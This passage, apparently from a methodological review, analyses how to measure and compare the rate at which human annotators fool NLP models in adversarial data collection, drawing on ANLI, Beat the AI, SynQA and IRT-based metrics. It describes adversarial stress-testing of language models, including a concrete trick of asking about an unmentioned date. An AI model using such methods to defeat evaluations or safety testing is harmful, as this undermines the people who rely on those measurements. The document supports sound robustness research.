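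One linguist's count probably understates how much a larger group would disagree. In ANLI, the checkers agreed with the writer's label 84% to 86% of the time, about the same as in SNLI. These figures must describe only confirmed examples, since the checkers rejected around half of the claimed errors in the later rounds. They imply that roughly one confirmed error in three had a dissenting checker. *VariErr NLI* (2024) cites a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who had 50 crowdworkers label each of nearly 500 NLI items and concluded that the disagreements were not just noise. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) includes an item about a television pundit on which the votes for the three labels split 40%, 30% and 30%. With only two or three checkers, an item like that passes or fails more or less by chance.

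People disagree more about some kinds of inference than others. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025), raw agreement on one dataset was 90% where the explanation was that the text doesn't mention something, and 76% where it depended on what a speaker implies. Greg's survey is of the second kind, which annotators found useful for fooling models. People can disagree even more about images. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) reports on a challenge that collected image-label pairs meant to fool vision models. For 38.5% of the 10,668 pairs, fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed on whether the label fitted.

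Disagreement of this sort also keeps the fooling rate above zero, however good the labelling is. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that even a perfectly careful annotator will sometimes disagree with the majority and be marked wrong. The same holds for a perfect model. One could drop every contested item, but that would also remove hard items that have a definite answer, because careless checkers disagree with careful ones on them.

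More votes help to tell these cases apart, especially if the votes don't all count equally. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, treat labelling as an exam whose answer key is unknown. In the simplest version, the chance that an annotator with ability θ labels an item of difficulty β correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The method starts with the majority-vote labels, then alternates between using the labels to estimate checkers' abilities and items' difficulties and using those estimates to update the labels. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 and two possible labels, equally likely beforehand. Two checkers of ability 0.5 reject the writer's label and one of ability 3 accepts it. A majority vote would discard the example. In the model, each vote adds the checker's ability minus the item's difficulty (θ − β) to the log-odds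 of the label it supports. The votes add 3 for the writer's label and 1 for the other, so the writer's label has a probability of about 88%.

In tests on six datasets with known answers, these models recovered the right label more consistently than most of the alternatives, but they weren't the best on every dataset. They could save valid examples that a majority of checkers got wrong, but they need enough votes from each checker to estimate ability. They also assume that every item has one correct label, so they would have to choose one for Greg's survey too.

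## Does the fooling rate fall as models improve?

Kiela and colleagues built Dynabench on the expectation that people will fool stronger models less often, because those models have fewer weaknesses. They cite the fall in this rate over four rounds of hate-speech data as a sign that the models improved. They also expect expert linguists to fool models much more often than crowdworkers do, and predict that the experts' rate will drop quickly if the cycle of fooling and retraining works as intended.

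A falling rate supports this expectation only if the model was the main thing that changed. Researchers often also change the rules, the pay and the texts between rounds. Experiments that test several models under the same protocol give better evidence, especially if they assign annotators to models at random.

### Three models in *Beat the AI*

Bartolo and colleagues gave workers the same question-writing task against three models: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. BiDAF is an older design that predates large pretrained language models like the other two. The researchers trained all three on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset, and took the passages from it.

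| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 on SQuAD | 77.5% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Claimed fooling rate | 59.4% | 47.1% | 44.0% |
| Mean time per task | 551.8 s | 722.4 s | 686.4 s |
| Estimated time per attempt | 66 s | 68 s | 60 s |

The models with higher SQuAD scores had lower fooling rates, and the gaps between models were similar on both measures in percentage points. BERT's F1 score was 12.8 points higher than BiDAF's, and its fooling rate was 12.3 points lower. Between BERT and RoBERTa, the differences were 3.3 and 3.1 points. In relative terms, however, the fooling rate improved much less. From BiDAF to RoBERTa, it fell by 26%, while the shortfall from a perfect F1 score shrank by 72%.

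Completion times don't rise steadily as models get stronger. If workers wrote five successful questions per task, as the estimates in the last row assume, they spent less time on each attempt against RoBERTa than against BERT. They could have been more practiced, which would raise the fooling rate, or less careful, which would lower it. Since the rates for BERT and RoBERTa are only three points apart, a modest change in effort could account for much of the gap.

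Each of the three models also had its own annotation experiment, so the workers may have differed in skill or experience between models. To qualify, every worker had to complete a trial task against BiDAF. This favoured people who were good at fooling BiDAF and gave them practice at it, which may have raised its fooling rate relative to the other two models.

The questions changed with the model too. The longest run of words that a question shared with its passage averaged 2.2 words for questions that fooled BiDAF, 2.1 for BERT and 2.0 for RoBERTa, compared with 3.0 in SQuAD. The answers also became slightly longer. Selection explains some of this, because the dataset only contains questions that fooled the model, and easy questions rarely fool a strong one. But workers could see the model's answers and try again, so they probably also wrote harder questions when the easy ones failed. If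 so, the fall in the fooling rate understates how much better RoBERTa would do than BiDAF on the questions people wrote for BiDAF.

### Three rounds of ANLI

Nie and colleagues read ANLI's falling error rates as a sign of how far the models had come in three rounds. They add that the number of tries and the time per validated error both rose in later rounds. This is how the rounds compare:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3, all texts | Round 3, Wikipedia only |
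|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, more data | RoBERTa, more data |
| Maximum tries | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Validated fooling rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% | 6.92% |
| Tries, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) | 7.4 (5) |
| Seconds per validated error, mean (median) | 199 (125) | 355 (189) | 284 (157) | 337 (190) |
| Mean seconds divided by mean tries | 59 | 56 | 44 | 46 |

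The statement about tries and time holds for the first two rounds, but from the second round to the third, the mean time fell by a fifth and the mean number of tries stayed the same. On Wikipedia passages alone, the number of tries rose, but the mean time still fell slightly. The number of tries also adds little evidence beyond the fooling rate, because each can be roughly calculated from the other. Dividing 1 by the claimed fooling rate gives 3.4, 6.0, 5.7 and 6.8 for the four columns, which is close to the published mean numbers of tries.

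The biggest fall in the fooling rate, from 18.33% to 8.07%, came when Nie and colleagues replaced BERT with RoBERTa. They also added training data, gave writers a randomly chosen copy of the model at each turn, doubled the maximum number of tries and increased the pay. Higher pay should encourage effort and so raise the rate, which makes the fall more impressive. The random copies lower it, but probably not by much, because they shared many weaknesses. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data as those copies, which included the first round's examples but not the second's, got only 19.3% of the second round's test set right, compared with the 33% it would get by guessing.

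The higher limit on tries is a more serious problem, because extra attempts on hard contexts lower the rate per attempt. There is a ceiling on how much it can explain, however. In the first round, 70.32% of attempts failed to fool the model. As an extreme case, suppose that all of these failures belonged to jobs in which the worker used up all five tries, and that five more tries on each of those jobs would have failed as well. A limit of 10 would then have added 70.32 attempts for every 100 and no successes:

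18.33% / 1.7032 = 10.8%

The rate in the second round was even lower, at 8.07%. The extreme case also overstates the effect of the retry limit, because some workers must have failed once or twice before succeeding. Unless the higher limit changed how people wrote their first five attempts, at least part of the fall must have another cause, and the stronger model is the most obvious candidate.

A fairer comparison is between the second round and the Wikipedia part of the third, because both used the same model architecture, retry limit and general source of texts. The main change to the model was the extra training data from the second round. The validated rate fell from 8.07% to 6.92%. However, pay rose again, and workers seem to have spent almost a fifth less time on each try. The model may also have improved little in general, since its accuracy on SNLI rose by only 0.1 percentage points.

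The fooling rate depends on the passages used. In the third round, subtracting the Wikipedia examples from the totals gives a validated rate of about 9.0% on the news, fiction and other texts. The models and the retry limit were the same as for the Wikipedia passages, so changing the texts moved the rate by about two points, nearly twice the fall between the second and third rounds on Wikipedia.

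### A randomised comparison of four models

*Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* avoids most of these problems. The researchers ran a randomised controlled trial with the fooling rate as the outcome. They compared four versions of RoBERTa-Large that differed in their training:

- The first version trained only on SQuAD.
- The second also trained on AdversarialQA, the 30,000 training questions from *Beat the AI*.
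- The third, SynQA, started with 314,811 machine-generated questions about SQuAD passages and then trained on the same human-written data as the second.
- The fourth, SynQA-Ext, had another 1.5 million machine-generated questions about other Wikipedia passages in its first stage.

To generate the questions, one model picked out likely answers in a passage and another wrote a question for each. Six question-answering models then tried to answer each question. The researchers kept a question if at least five models gave the intended answer. Otherwise, they replaced the intended answer with one that at least two models agreed on, or discarded the question if no two agreed.

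In the trial, a hash of each worker's identifier determined which model the worker faced. Workers didn't know which model they had, and the base pay was the same for all four models. Nobody could write more than 50 questions, which stopped a few prolific workers from dominating the results. An expert checked every question that fooled a model. The researchers found that all 50 questions in a sample the model had answered correctly were valid, so they skipped this check for the rest of the correctly answered questions.

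| Training | Annotators | Questions | Seconds per question | Validated rate, pooled | Validated rate, averaged over annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 33 | 705 | 97.4 | 21.4% | 20.7% |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA | 40 | 798 | 95.9 | 15.5% | 17.6% |
| SynQA | 32 | 820 | 112.6 | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| SynQA-Ext | 30 | 769 | 85.2 | 9.2% | 12.3% |

Training on SynQA's synthetic questions halved the average fooling rate, from 17.6% to 8.8%. This is probably not because annotators tried less hard, since those who faced SynQA spent the most time on each question. SynQA-Ext had far more training data than SynQA, yet annotators fooled it more often while spending a quarter less time per question.

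How much of this could be chance? With p₁ and p₂ as the pooled rates of two models and n₁ and n₂ as the numbers of questions, the standard error of the difference would be:

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

This treats every question as independent. But some people are better than others at fooling models, so questions by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. If each annotator writes m questions and the correlation between two questions by the same person is ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Annotators in the trial wrote about 23 questions each. ρ is unknown, but 0.05 seems plausible. At an average rate of 15%, annotators' individual rates would then have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. With ρ = 0.05, the variance would be 2.1 times as large and the margins of error about 45% wider.

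| Comparison | Difference in pooled rate | 95% margin, independent questions | 95% margin, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only and SQuAD + AdversarialQA | 5.9 points | ±3.9 | ±5.7 |
| SQuAD + AdversarialQA and SynQA | 8.8 points | ±3.0 | ±4.4 |
| SynQA-Ext and SynQA | 2.5 points | ±2.7 | ±3.9 |

Of these three differences, only the one between SQuAD + AdversarialQA and SynQA is clearly larger than chance would explain. The difference between the first two models is borderline and shrinks from 5.9 to 3.1 points if every annotator is given equal weight. The order of SynQA and SynQA-Ext is uncertain even if we treat all the questions as independent.

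These margins don't account for variation between training runs. The researchers trained each version six times from different random starting points, but annotators tested only one copy of each, chosen for its validation scores. Copies of the same version varied a lot on a set of simple diagnostic questions, so another copy of SynQA might have had a noticeably different fooling rate. The trial compares four trained models and is weaker evidence about the four training methods.

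### A possible counterexample

The fooling rate can also differ between models that perform almost equally well on ordinary questions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned workers to fool BERT, to fool ELECTRA, another pretrained model, or to write questions without a model. Each group wrote five questions about each of the same 10,000 passages, taken from the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles. Both adversarial groups earned a base of $0.75 for five questions, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model.

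The study was about which questions make better training data, but its counts also give rough fooling rates. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions. The datasets of successful questions contain 13,590 that fooled BERT and 17,468 that fooled ELECTRA, or about 27% and 35%. The workers fooled ELECTRA more often even though it had scored slightly higher on the ordinary validation set, with an F1 of 81.2% against BERT's 80.5%.

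Chance is unlikely to explain the eight-point gap. The three groups had 741 question writers in all, so each wrote about 200 questions on average. With ρ = 0.05 again, the margin of error would be only about two points. Labelling errors are harder to rule out, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions. Kaushik and colleagues also discarded all work by writers who made too many mistakes. If they discarded more in one group than in another, the true denominators may not be exactly equal.

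ELECTRA was easier to fool, but its lead on the validation set is too small to call it the stronger model. The gap in fooling rate between these two nearly equal models is still more than twice the gap between BERT and RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, and almost as large as the gap between SynQA and the model without synthetic data. This makes it hard to infer a model's general quality from its fooling rate. ELECTRA may have had weaknesses that workers easily discovered but that rarely matter for ordinary questions.

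### Order and size

The evidence supports ranking models by fooling rate when the gap is large and the protocol is the same. BiDAF was easier to fool than RoBERTa, and the model trained without synthetic data was easier to fool than SynQA. In both cases, the model that was harder to fool also did better on other tests. Smaller gaps are less reliable, because differences in the workers, their effort or the particular copy of the model can change the rate by just as much. Even a large and statistically solid gap may only rank the models by how easily these workers fool them, as the comparison of BERT and ELECTRA shows.

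The size of a gap in fooling rate is harder to interpret. In *Beat the AI*, each extra point of F1 on SQuAD went with a fooling rate about one point lower, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio elsewhere. For BERT and ELECTRA, a higher F1 went with a higher fooling rate. In the randomised trial, changes in fooling rate also did not match changes in F1 on adversarial test sets. Adding AdversarialQA to the training data doubled F1 on the stored questions that had fooled RoBERTa, from 26.4% to 53.1%, but lowered the average fooling rate by only 3.1 points. Adding SynQA's synthetic questions as well raised F1 by only another 4.9 points but halved the fooling rate.

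The researchers conclude from the trial that stored adversarial questions may underestimate improvements in robustness against live annotators. The second step fits that conclusion, but for the first step the stored questions suggest a much larger improvement than the annotators found. This may be partly because AdversarialQA teaches a model to handle the kinds of questions in its own test sets, while live annotators can try other kinds.

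Comparisons between projects are even less informative about size. Sheng and colleagues compare their validated rate of 37.69% for questions about pictures with ANLI's 9.52%, and suggest that models are "a lot easier" to fool on the visual task. Annotators fooled the visual model four times as often by validated rates, but 2.4 times as often by claimed rates (43.71% and 18.54%). The projects also used different models, rules and standards for checking, so neither ratio measures the difficulty of the task alone.

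Even within one protocol, a ratio can be less precise than it sounds. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* describes its best model as roughly twice as hard to beat. In the pooled figures, annotators needed about 6.5 questions per validated error against the model without synthetic data and about 15 against SynQA, or 2.3 times as many. With ρ = 0.05, the 95% range for this ratio is about 1.5 to 3.6. The ratio also measures only how many more questions these annotators had to write. Ordinary users, who aren't trying to fool the model, might see a much smaller or larger change in the number of errors.

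## What else changes the fooling rate, and how can two models be compared fairly?

The fooling rate can vary widely for the same model. In a 2022 contest run by the organisers of a workshop on dynamic adversarial data collection, each team wrote 100 questions against one fixed question-answering model. Romero Diaz and colleagues fooled it 47 times by the platform's count. *longhorns at DADC 2022* (Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team fooled it 62 times, though the organisers had yet to validate that figure.

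The model came from the research behind *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, in which crowdworkers fooled the two best versions on only 7% and 9% of attempts. The passages and the checking were different in the contest, but these differences seem too small to explain the gap. Both contest teams included people with postgraduate training in linguistics, and they worked far longer on each question than the crowdworkers did.

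### Skill and practice

Before the contest, Kovatchev and colleagues listed constructions and kinds of reasoning that they expected to be hard for the model, and tried each on a small sample of questions. The model handled most of them well. Only a few strategies reliably fooled it more than half the time, and the team concentrated on the best ones in the contest. One was to ask about a date that the passage doesn't mention. In one passage, the Opry, a music show, moved to the Hillsboro Theatre in October 1934 and to the Dixie Tabernacle on June 13, 1936. The team asked where the show was on June 13, 1935. The model answered the Dixie Tabernacle, apparently because the day and month matched.

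An annotator who doesn't know these strategies will probably have a much lower fooling rate, and may improve by discovering them. But the evidence that practice helps is thin. One member of Romero Diaz's team worked alone over four sessions, and the share of successful questions rose from 0% to 44%, 50% and then 61%. Leaving out questions that the platform had scored wrongly, 21 of 43 questions succeeded, which fits these percentages only if the first session had between three and five questions. Someone with a constant 50% chance of success would fail on four questions in a row about 6% of the time, and the differences between the other three sessions could easily be chance.

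It is also unclear whether groups do better. Pairs from the same team succeeded on 59% of questions, compared with 49% for the annotator working alone, but that difference could be due to chance. All three together succeeded on only 5 of 13. Kovatchev and colleagues had the impression that larger groups were more successful, with up to about ten people agreeing on a question, but they didn't measure it. Groups certainly take more time. Each success took the lone annotator 26 minutes and a pair 46 minutes, counting both people's time.

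### Writing with an assistant

Software can also raise the fooling rate several times over. In *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues gave some workers a language-model assistant that suggested questions about the passage. Workers could accept, edit or ignore its suggestions. The researchers assigned workers to conditions at random, drew all passages from the same set and used the same target model throughout.

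They varied the assistant's training data and the order of its suggestions. It could start with the questions it rated most likely, those the target model answered worst, or those on which the target model was least confident. In some conditions it also suggested the answer. The table gives the validated fooling rate in each condition, with the time per validated success in brackets.

| Workers' task | Assistant's training data | Likeliest first | Worst answered first | Least confident first |
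|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write ordinary questions | SQuAD | 0.62% (8,708 s) | 4.02% (1,760 s) | 2.77% (3,018 s) |
| Fool the model | SQuAD | 2.25% (3,501 s) | 4.66% (1,750 s) | 2.41% (3,317 s) |
| Fool the model | AdversarialQA | 3.09% (2,458 s) | 6.30% (1,262 s) | 5.20% (1,776 s) |
| Fool the model | Both | 2.64% (2,724 s) | 4.86% (1,922 s) | 4.87% (1,690 s) |
| Fool the model, with suggested answers | AdversarialQA | 5.63% (988 s) | 9.46% (668 s) | 7.80% (854 s) |
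| Fool the model, with suggested answers | Both | 2.90% (2,196 s) | 9.53% (785 s) | 4.48% (1,841 s) |

Without an assistant, workers who tried to fool this model succeeded on 1.86% of questions, or once every 4,863 seconds. The best assistant raised the rate fivefold, and the fastest cut the time per success to a seventh. Workers who wrote ordinary questions, with no bonus for errors, still fooled the model 4.02% of the time when the assistant started with the questions it answered worst. That rate is more than twice that of workers who tried to fool the model unaided.

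A fooling rate of 9.53% therefore measures how often workers and an assistant together fool the model. If two models are compared this way and the assistant first suggests questions that one model gets wrong, the other model has an unfair advantage. A fair comparison would rank the suggestions for each model by that model's own errors, or rank them without using either model's errors.

### Feedback and pay

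Feedback should also make annotators better at fooling the model. Besides the model's probabilities, Dynabench can show how much each word contributed to the model's answer, so annotators can see which words to change. Kiela and colleagues don't report how much this raises the fooling rate.

Pay affects how long people are willing to spend on a question. In the experiment with BERT and ELECTRA, Kaushik and colleagues set the base pay so that workers would earn $15 an hour. At that wage, the $0.15 bonus for fooling the model is worth 36 seconds of work. A worker who can always start another task would lose money by spending an extra minute to fool the model. In the trial of synthetic training data, $0.20 paid for around 100 seconds of work, so the $0.50 bonus was worth about four minutes. We would expect people to try harder there.

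The same pay can give workers different incentives against different models. For a worker who expects to fool the model on one question in three, Kaushik's bonus is worth an average of five cents per question. If the worker expects to succeed on only one question in fifty, the bonus is worth about a third of a cent per question, and the worker may stop trying. A strong model would then look stronger than it is. Researchers could offset this by paying more per success against the stronger model, but then the pay would differ between the two.

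### Passages and prompts

Annotators can fool a model more easily with some texts than with others, as the change of passages in ANLI's third round suggested. In the 2022 contest, Romero Diaz and colleagues fooled the model with 16 of their 24 questions about science, literature, music and technology, but with only 29 of the other 76, which were about topics such as sport and history. These groups were chosen with hindsight, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. Romero Diaz and colleagues suspect that they did better on topics they knew and on passages that told a story. Both contest teams also skipped passages that looked unpromising, which must have raised their rates, and Romero Diaz and colleagues did not count how many they skipped.

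Successes are also unevenly spread in the data of Kaushik and colleagues. If each of the five questions about a passage had the same independent 27% chance of fooling BERT, at least one would have fooled it on about 80% of the 10,000 passages. The actual figure was at most 55%, because a worker who fooled the model once on a passage tended to fool it again. Either the passage or the worker could be the reason, since the same person wrote all five questions.

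The fooling rate can also depend on what annotators start from. For sentiment analysis on Dynabench, some annotators edited a sentence from a real review while others wrote one from scratch. Kiela and colleagues prefer editing because it produced more varied language, but they don't say which group fooled the model more often.

### Rates from different tasks

Kiela and colleagues warn that Dynabench's four tasks used different interfaces and target models. The tasks also had different annotators. The hate-speech project hired analysts and gave them training and feedback throughout, whereas the other tasks relied on crowdworkers for most of their examples. A model is also more likely to be right by luck on some of the tasks than on others.

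| Task | Validated rate | What the model chooses | Error rate of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI | 33.24% | One of three labels | 67% |
| Question answering | 33.74% | Words in a passage | Close to 100% |
| Sentiment analysis | 35.00% | One of three labels | 67% |
| Hate speech | 43.90% | One of two labels | 50% |

NLI and question answering have almost the same fooling rate, but random guessing would produce far more errors in question answering. On hate speech, the model did only slightly better than random guessing. The guessing rates assume that each label is correct equally often.

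We can't correct for this by dividing by the guessing rate, because annotators can learn what a predictable model will do and push its accuracy below chance, which they can't do to a model that guesses at random. A model that always gives the same wrong answer to a certain kind of question would have an error rate near 100% once annotators discovered this, even with two labels.

### Designing a fair comparison

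*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem for attack success rates, the share of attempts that get a language model to produce forbidden output. It gives the analogy of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one, but doctors followed the first group for two years and the second for three. More patients would make both percentages more precise, but the comparison would still be meaningless.

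They give two conditions that together are enough for a meaningful comparison. The quantities that the rates estimate must be worth comparing, and the rates must measure those quantities accurately. A fooling rate estimates the chance that an annotator from a certain population, with certain texts, tools, pay and time, fools the model on an attempt. To attribute a difference in rates to the models, researchers have to keep the annotator population and all of these conditions the same.

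A randomised trial is the most direct way to compare two models fairly. Researchers recruit one pool of annotators, assign each person to a model at random and don't tell them which model they have. They test both models over the same period, because the available annotators change and successful tricks can spread. Both groups get the same selection of passages, the same tools and the same pay. They make a fixed number of attempts whether or not they succeed, so that a retry cap can't distort the rate, and nobody may skip a passage. The checkers shouldn't know which model an example was written for either, because stricter checking of one group would lower its rate.

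The trial of synthetic training data met most of these conditions, and Kaushik and colleagues also assigned their workers at random. In a talk abstract in the proceedings of *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection* (2022), Sam Bowman of New York University rejects adversarial test sets as lasting benchmarks but accepts this kind of live head-to-head comparison between models.

Comparisons between separate studies are much harder to interpret. Bartolo and colleagues compare the 1.86% fooling rate for their ELECTRA model with the 8.8% that *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* reports for RoBERTa. They attribute the difference mainly to ELECTRA's greater robustness and to tighter checking. But workers also spent nearly twice as long on each question in the RoBERTa trial, and the passages were different. Kaushik and colleagues'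 workers found ELECTRA easier to fool than BERT. This doesn't contradict Bartolo and colleagues, whose comparison didn't include BERT and used different training data, but it is a reason not to assume ELECTRA is more robust.

Random assignment doesn't help if the two models are attacked in rounds that are months apart. Researchers then need to keep an old model frozen and have some annotators attack it in every round, as Wallace and colleagues did in one arm of their 20-round experiment. Suppose annotators fool the old model on 20% of attempts in the first round. In the second round, they fool a new model on 12% and the old one on 15%. The new model's advantage is the three-point difference between the two models in the second round. The other five points of the fall from 20% to 12% also appeared against the old model, which hadn't changed, so they must come from the annotators, the texts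 or something else.

This control can mislead if the same people return each round and remember what worked against the frozen model. They will then fool the frozen model more often, and the new model will look better by comparison. Using new annotators in each round would avoid this, as long as the researchers recruit them in the same way.

### How many attempts are needed?

Let p₁ and p₂ be the true fooling rates of two models. The number of independent attempts needed per model is approximately:

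n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference where there is none to 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For fooling rates of 10% and 8%, the sum in square brackets is 0.1636 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so n is about 3,200.

Because attempts by the same annotator are correlated, researchers must also multiply n by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per annotator and ρ is the correlation between them. This is the same correction as for the randomised trial. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, so researchers need about 11,000 attempts per model.

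| Attempts per annotator | Design effect | Attempts per model | Annotators per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3,200 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 4,700 | 470 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 11,100 | 220 |
| 200 | 10.95 | 35,100 | 180 |

Asking each annotator for more attempts soon brings little benefit. Going from 50 to 200 attempts each triples the total number of attempts but reduces the number of annotators needed per model by only about 40, and at least 160 would be needed however many attempts each person made. At the synthetic-data trial's pay rates, collecting 11,100 attempts for each of two models would cost about $5,400 in wages and bonuses, before fees and checking. A large laboratory could afford this, but researchers have usually collected far fewer attempts. The trial had around 800 questions per model, so for fooling rates near 10%, it could be expected to detect only differences of at least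 five or six percentage points.

The requirement is even higher if annotators write several questions about each passage. A standard model of clustered successes (the beta-binomial), fitted to Kaushik and colleagues' counts, gives a correlation of roughly 0.4 between questions that one worker wrote about the same passage. If each annotator writes five questions about each of ten passages, every question is grouped with four others about the same passage and 45 by the same annotator about other passages. The design effect is then 1 + 4 × 0.4 + 45 × 0.05 = 4.85, which raises the requirement to about 15,600 attempts per model. Asking for only one question per passage avoids this problem, but annotators then have to read more.

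Comparing better models takes larger trials. A fall from 2% to 1.6% is the same relative improvement as a fall from 10% to 8%, but detecting it takes about 17,300 independent attempts per model, or about 60,000 if each annotator makes 50 attempts. The rates in *Models in the Loop* were already this low without an assistant.

A comparison needs fewer attempts if every annotator tries to fool both models, in random order. Differences in skill then largely cancel out, because a skilled annotator raises both models' fooling rates. If skill carried over perfectly from one model to the other, about 3,000 attempts per model would be enough, however many each person made. But annotators may find a trick against one model and try it on the other. Random order spreads this effect evenly over the two models without removing it, and tricks may carry over better in one direction.

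### Estimating skill, difficulty and ability together

Researchers can also estimate annotators' skill and correct for it. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to analyse exams, does this with the kind of formula that Wullschleger and colleagues use for checkers. One version for fooling rates would be:

P(annotator a fools model m on passage c) = σ(sₐ + d_c − θₘ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

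Here sₐ is the annotator's skill, d_c is how much room the passage gives for tricks, and θₘ is the model's ability to resist them. Take a model with θ = 2.2 and a passage with d = 0. An annotator of average skill (s = 0) fools the model on 10% of attempts, one with s = 1 on 23%, and one with s = −1 on 4%. A model that the average annotator fools on 8% of attempts has a θ only about 0.25 higher. With ρ = 0.05, annotators' skills have a standard deviation of roughly 0.75 on this scale, which is three times the gap between the models. A few unusually skilled people in one group of annotators could therefore hide or reverse the gap.

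We can't use the formula to compare two models fairly if different annotators attacked each one and weren't assigned at random. If we raise one model's θ by 1 and the skill of everyone who attacked it by 1, all the predicted rates stay the same. The data therefore can't distinguish a strong model attacked by good annotators from a mediocre model attacked by mediocre ones. To tell these apart, we need either some annotators who attack both models or random assignment, which justifies assuming that the groups are equally skilled.

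Most uses of IRT in this field leave out the attackers and only analyse answers to a fixed set of questions. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use it to define AdvScore, which measures how much harder a dataset is for models than for people. They fit one formula to the answers of people and models together:

P(correct) = σ(γ(θ − β))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model, β is the question's difficulty, and γ is its discrimination, meaning how strongly the chance of a correct answer depends on ability. "What is a capital of Georgia?" has a γ near zero, because "Georgia" could mean the country or the American state and ability doesn't help much in guessing which. A simple success rate could make this question look as hard as a clear question about who founded Tbilisi.

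The score for each question is:

AdvScore = (1 + κ) × μ / (1 + δ)

The margin μ is the predicted chance that a skilled person answers correctly minus the chance that a skilled model does, where "skilled" means above the average of their own group. The discount δ measures how much the predicted chances vary among the best people, and should lower the score of ambiguous questions. The bonus κ raises the score of questions that separate strong from weak answerers. Sung and colleagues define κ as an integral that simplifies to 1 − e^−γ, so it depends only on γ.

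The discount doesn't work quite as intended, because it barely lowers the scores of the most ambiguous questions. When γ is near zero, the formula predicts a chance close to 50% for every expert, so δ is also near zero. These questions still score low because μ is near zero too. The discount mostly affects clear questions whose difficulty is close to the experts' level.

Sung and colleagues compared four datasets, averaging the scores over the questions in each. Their own dataset, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31, followed by TrickMe, an older set of trivia questions, at 0.13. The other two had negative scores (−0.07 and −0.21), meaning that models did better than people on them. AdvQA's lead is not strong evidence for the metric, since the researchers gave prizes to the writers with the highest AdvScores and experts removed unclear questions, leaving 182 of the original 399. The change in TrickMe's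 score is more useful evidence, as it was the highest with the models of 2020 and then fell sharply as newer models were included. AdvScore can therefore show when a fixed set of questions has become easier for models but not for people.

AdvScore can't replace the fooling rate, because it uses people's answers to questions and doesn't account for their skill at writing them. It also needs many human answers. Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 from 172 people for AdvQA. They acknowledge that AdvScore also ignores a model's confidence. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by using models' probabilities as well as their right and wrong answers. This could help in fooling experiments, where most attempts fail. The fooling rate counts a near miss like any other failed attempt, but the model's probabilities would show how close it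 came to an error.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a different way to address the shortage of informative attempts. A program combines simple requests with features that make them harder, and searches for prompts that the target model passes about half the time. The information an answer gives about the model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of passing. This is 0.25 at 50% and 0.09 at 90%, so prompts near the halfway point are almost three times as informative as prompts that fool the model one time in ten. A panel of reference models places all the prompts on one scale of difficulty, so two models tested with different prompts can still have comparable scores. The program only searches for new prompts when the existing ones are too easy or too hard for the target. The attacker's skill no longer varies, because the same program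 attacks every model.

This depends on the difficulty estimates being valid for models outside the panel. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) tested a related point on several ordinary benchmarks. It estimated difficulty from 12 models, then repeated the estimate 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and the difficulties hardly changed. That is reassuring, but any two of these repeats share ten models, so the check would probably miss a problem that only appears with a very different kind of model.

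The simplest form of IRT also assumes that if one question is harder than another for one model, it is harder for every model. This is often a reasonable approximation for ordinary exam questions. It is much less plausible for questions that annotators wrote by searching for one model's weaknesses, because these may be hard for that model and easy for another of the same overall ability.

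## Can examples that fooled one model be used to test another?

Measuring a live fooling rate requires new attempts against every model, which takes time and money. Storing the examples that fooled one model and using them to test others is much cheaper, and researchers do this with the test sets from ANLI and *Beat the AI*. However, a model's accuracy on such a set doesn't measure how often people could fool it, because the examples were written to fool a different model. If it gets 75% of them right, people who attacked it directly might fool it on half of their attempts, or on hardly any.

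The stored examples are also a skewed selection of what annotators wrote, since researchers kept only those that the target model got wrong. If f is the target and g is another model, g's accuracy on the stored set is:

P(g right | f wrong) = 1 − P(f and g both wrong) / P(f wrong)

For the target itself this is zero, however good the target is. For any other model, it depends on how many of the target's errors that model shares. Suppose annotators write 1,000 examples against model A, and two other models then answer all of them:

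| | Errors on all 1,000 | Errors shared with A | Accuracy on the stored set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (target) | 100 | 100 | 0% |
| Model B | 100 | 30 | 70% |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 50% |

C makes the fewest errors overall but scores 20 points lower than B on the stored set, because the set leaves out 70 of B's errors and only 10 of C's. C could be a model similar to A, such as the same architecture trained on more data. In practice the imbalance may be larger, because annotators see A's answers and aim for A's weaknesses.

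### Retraining the same model

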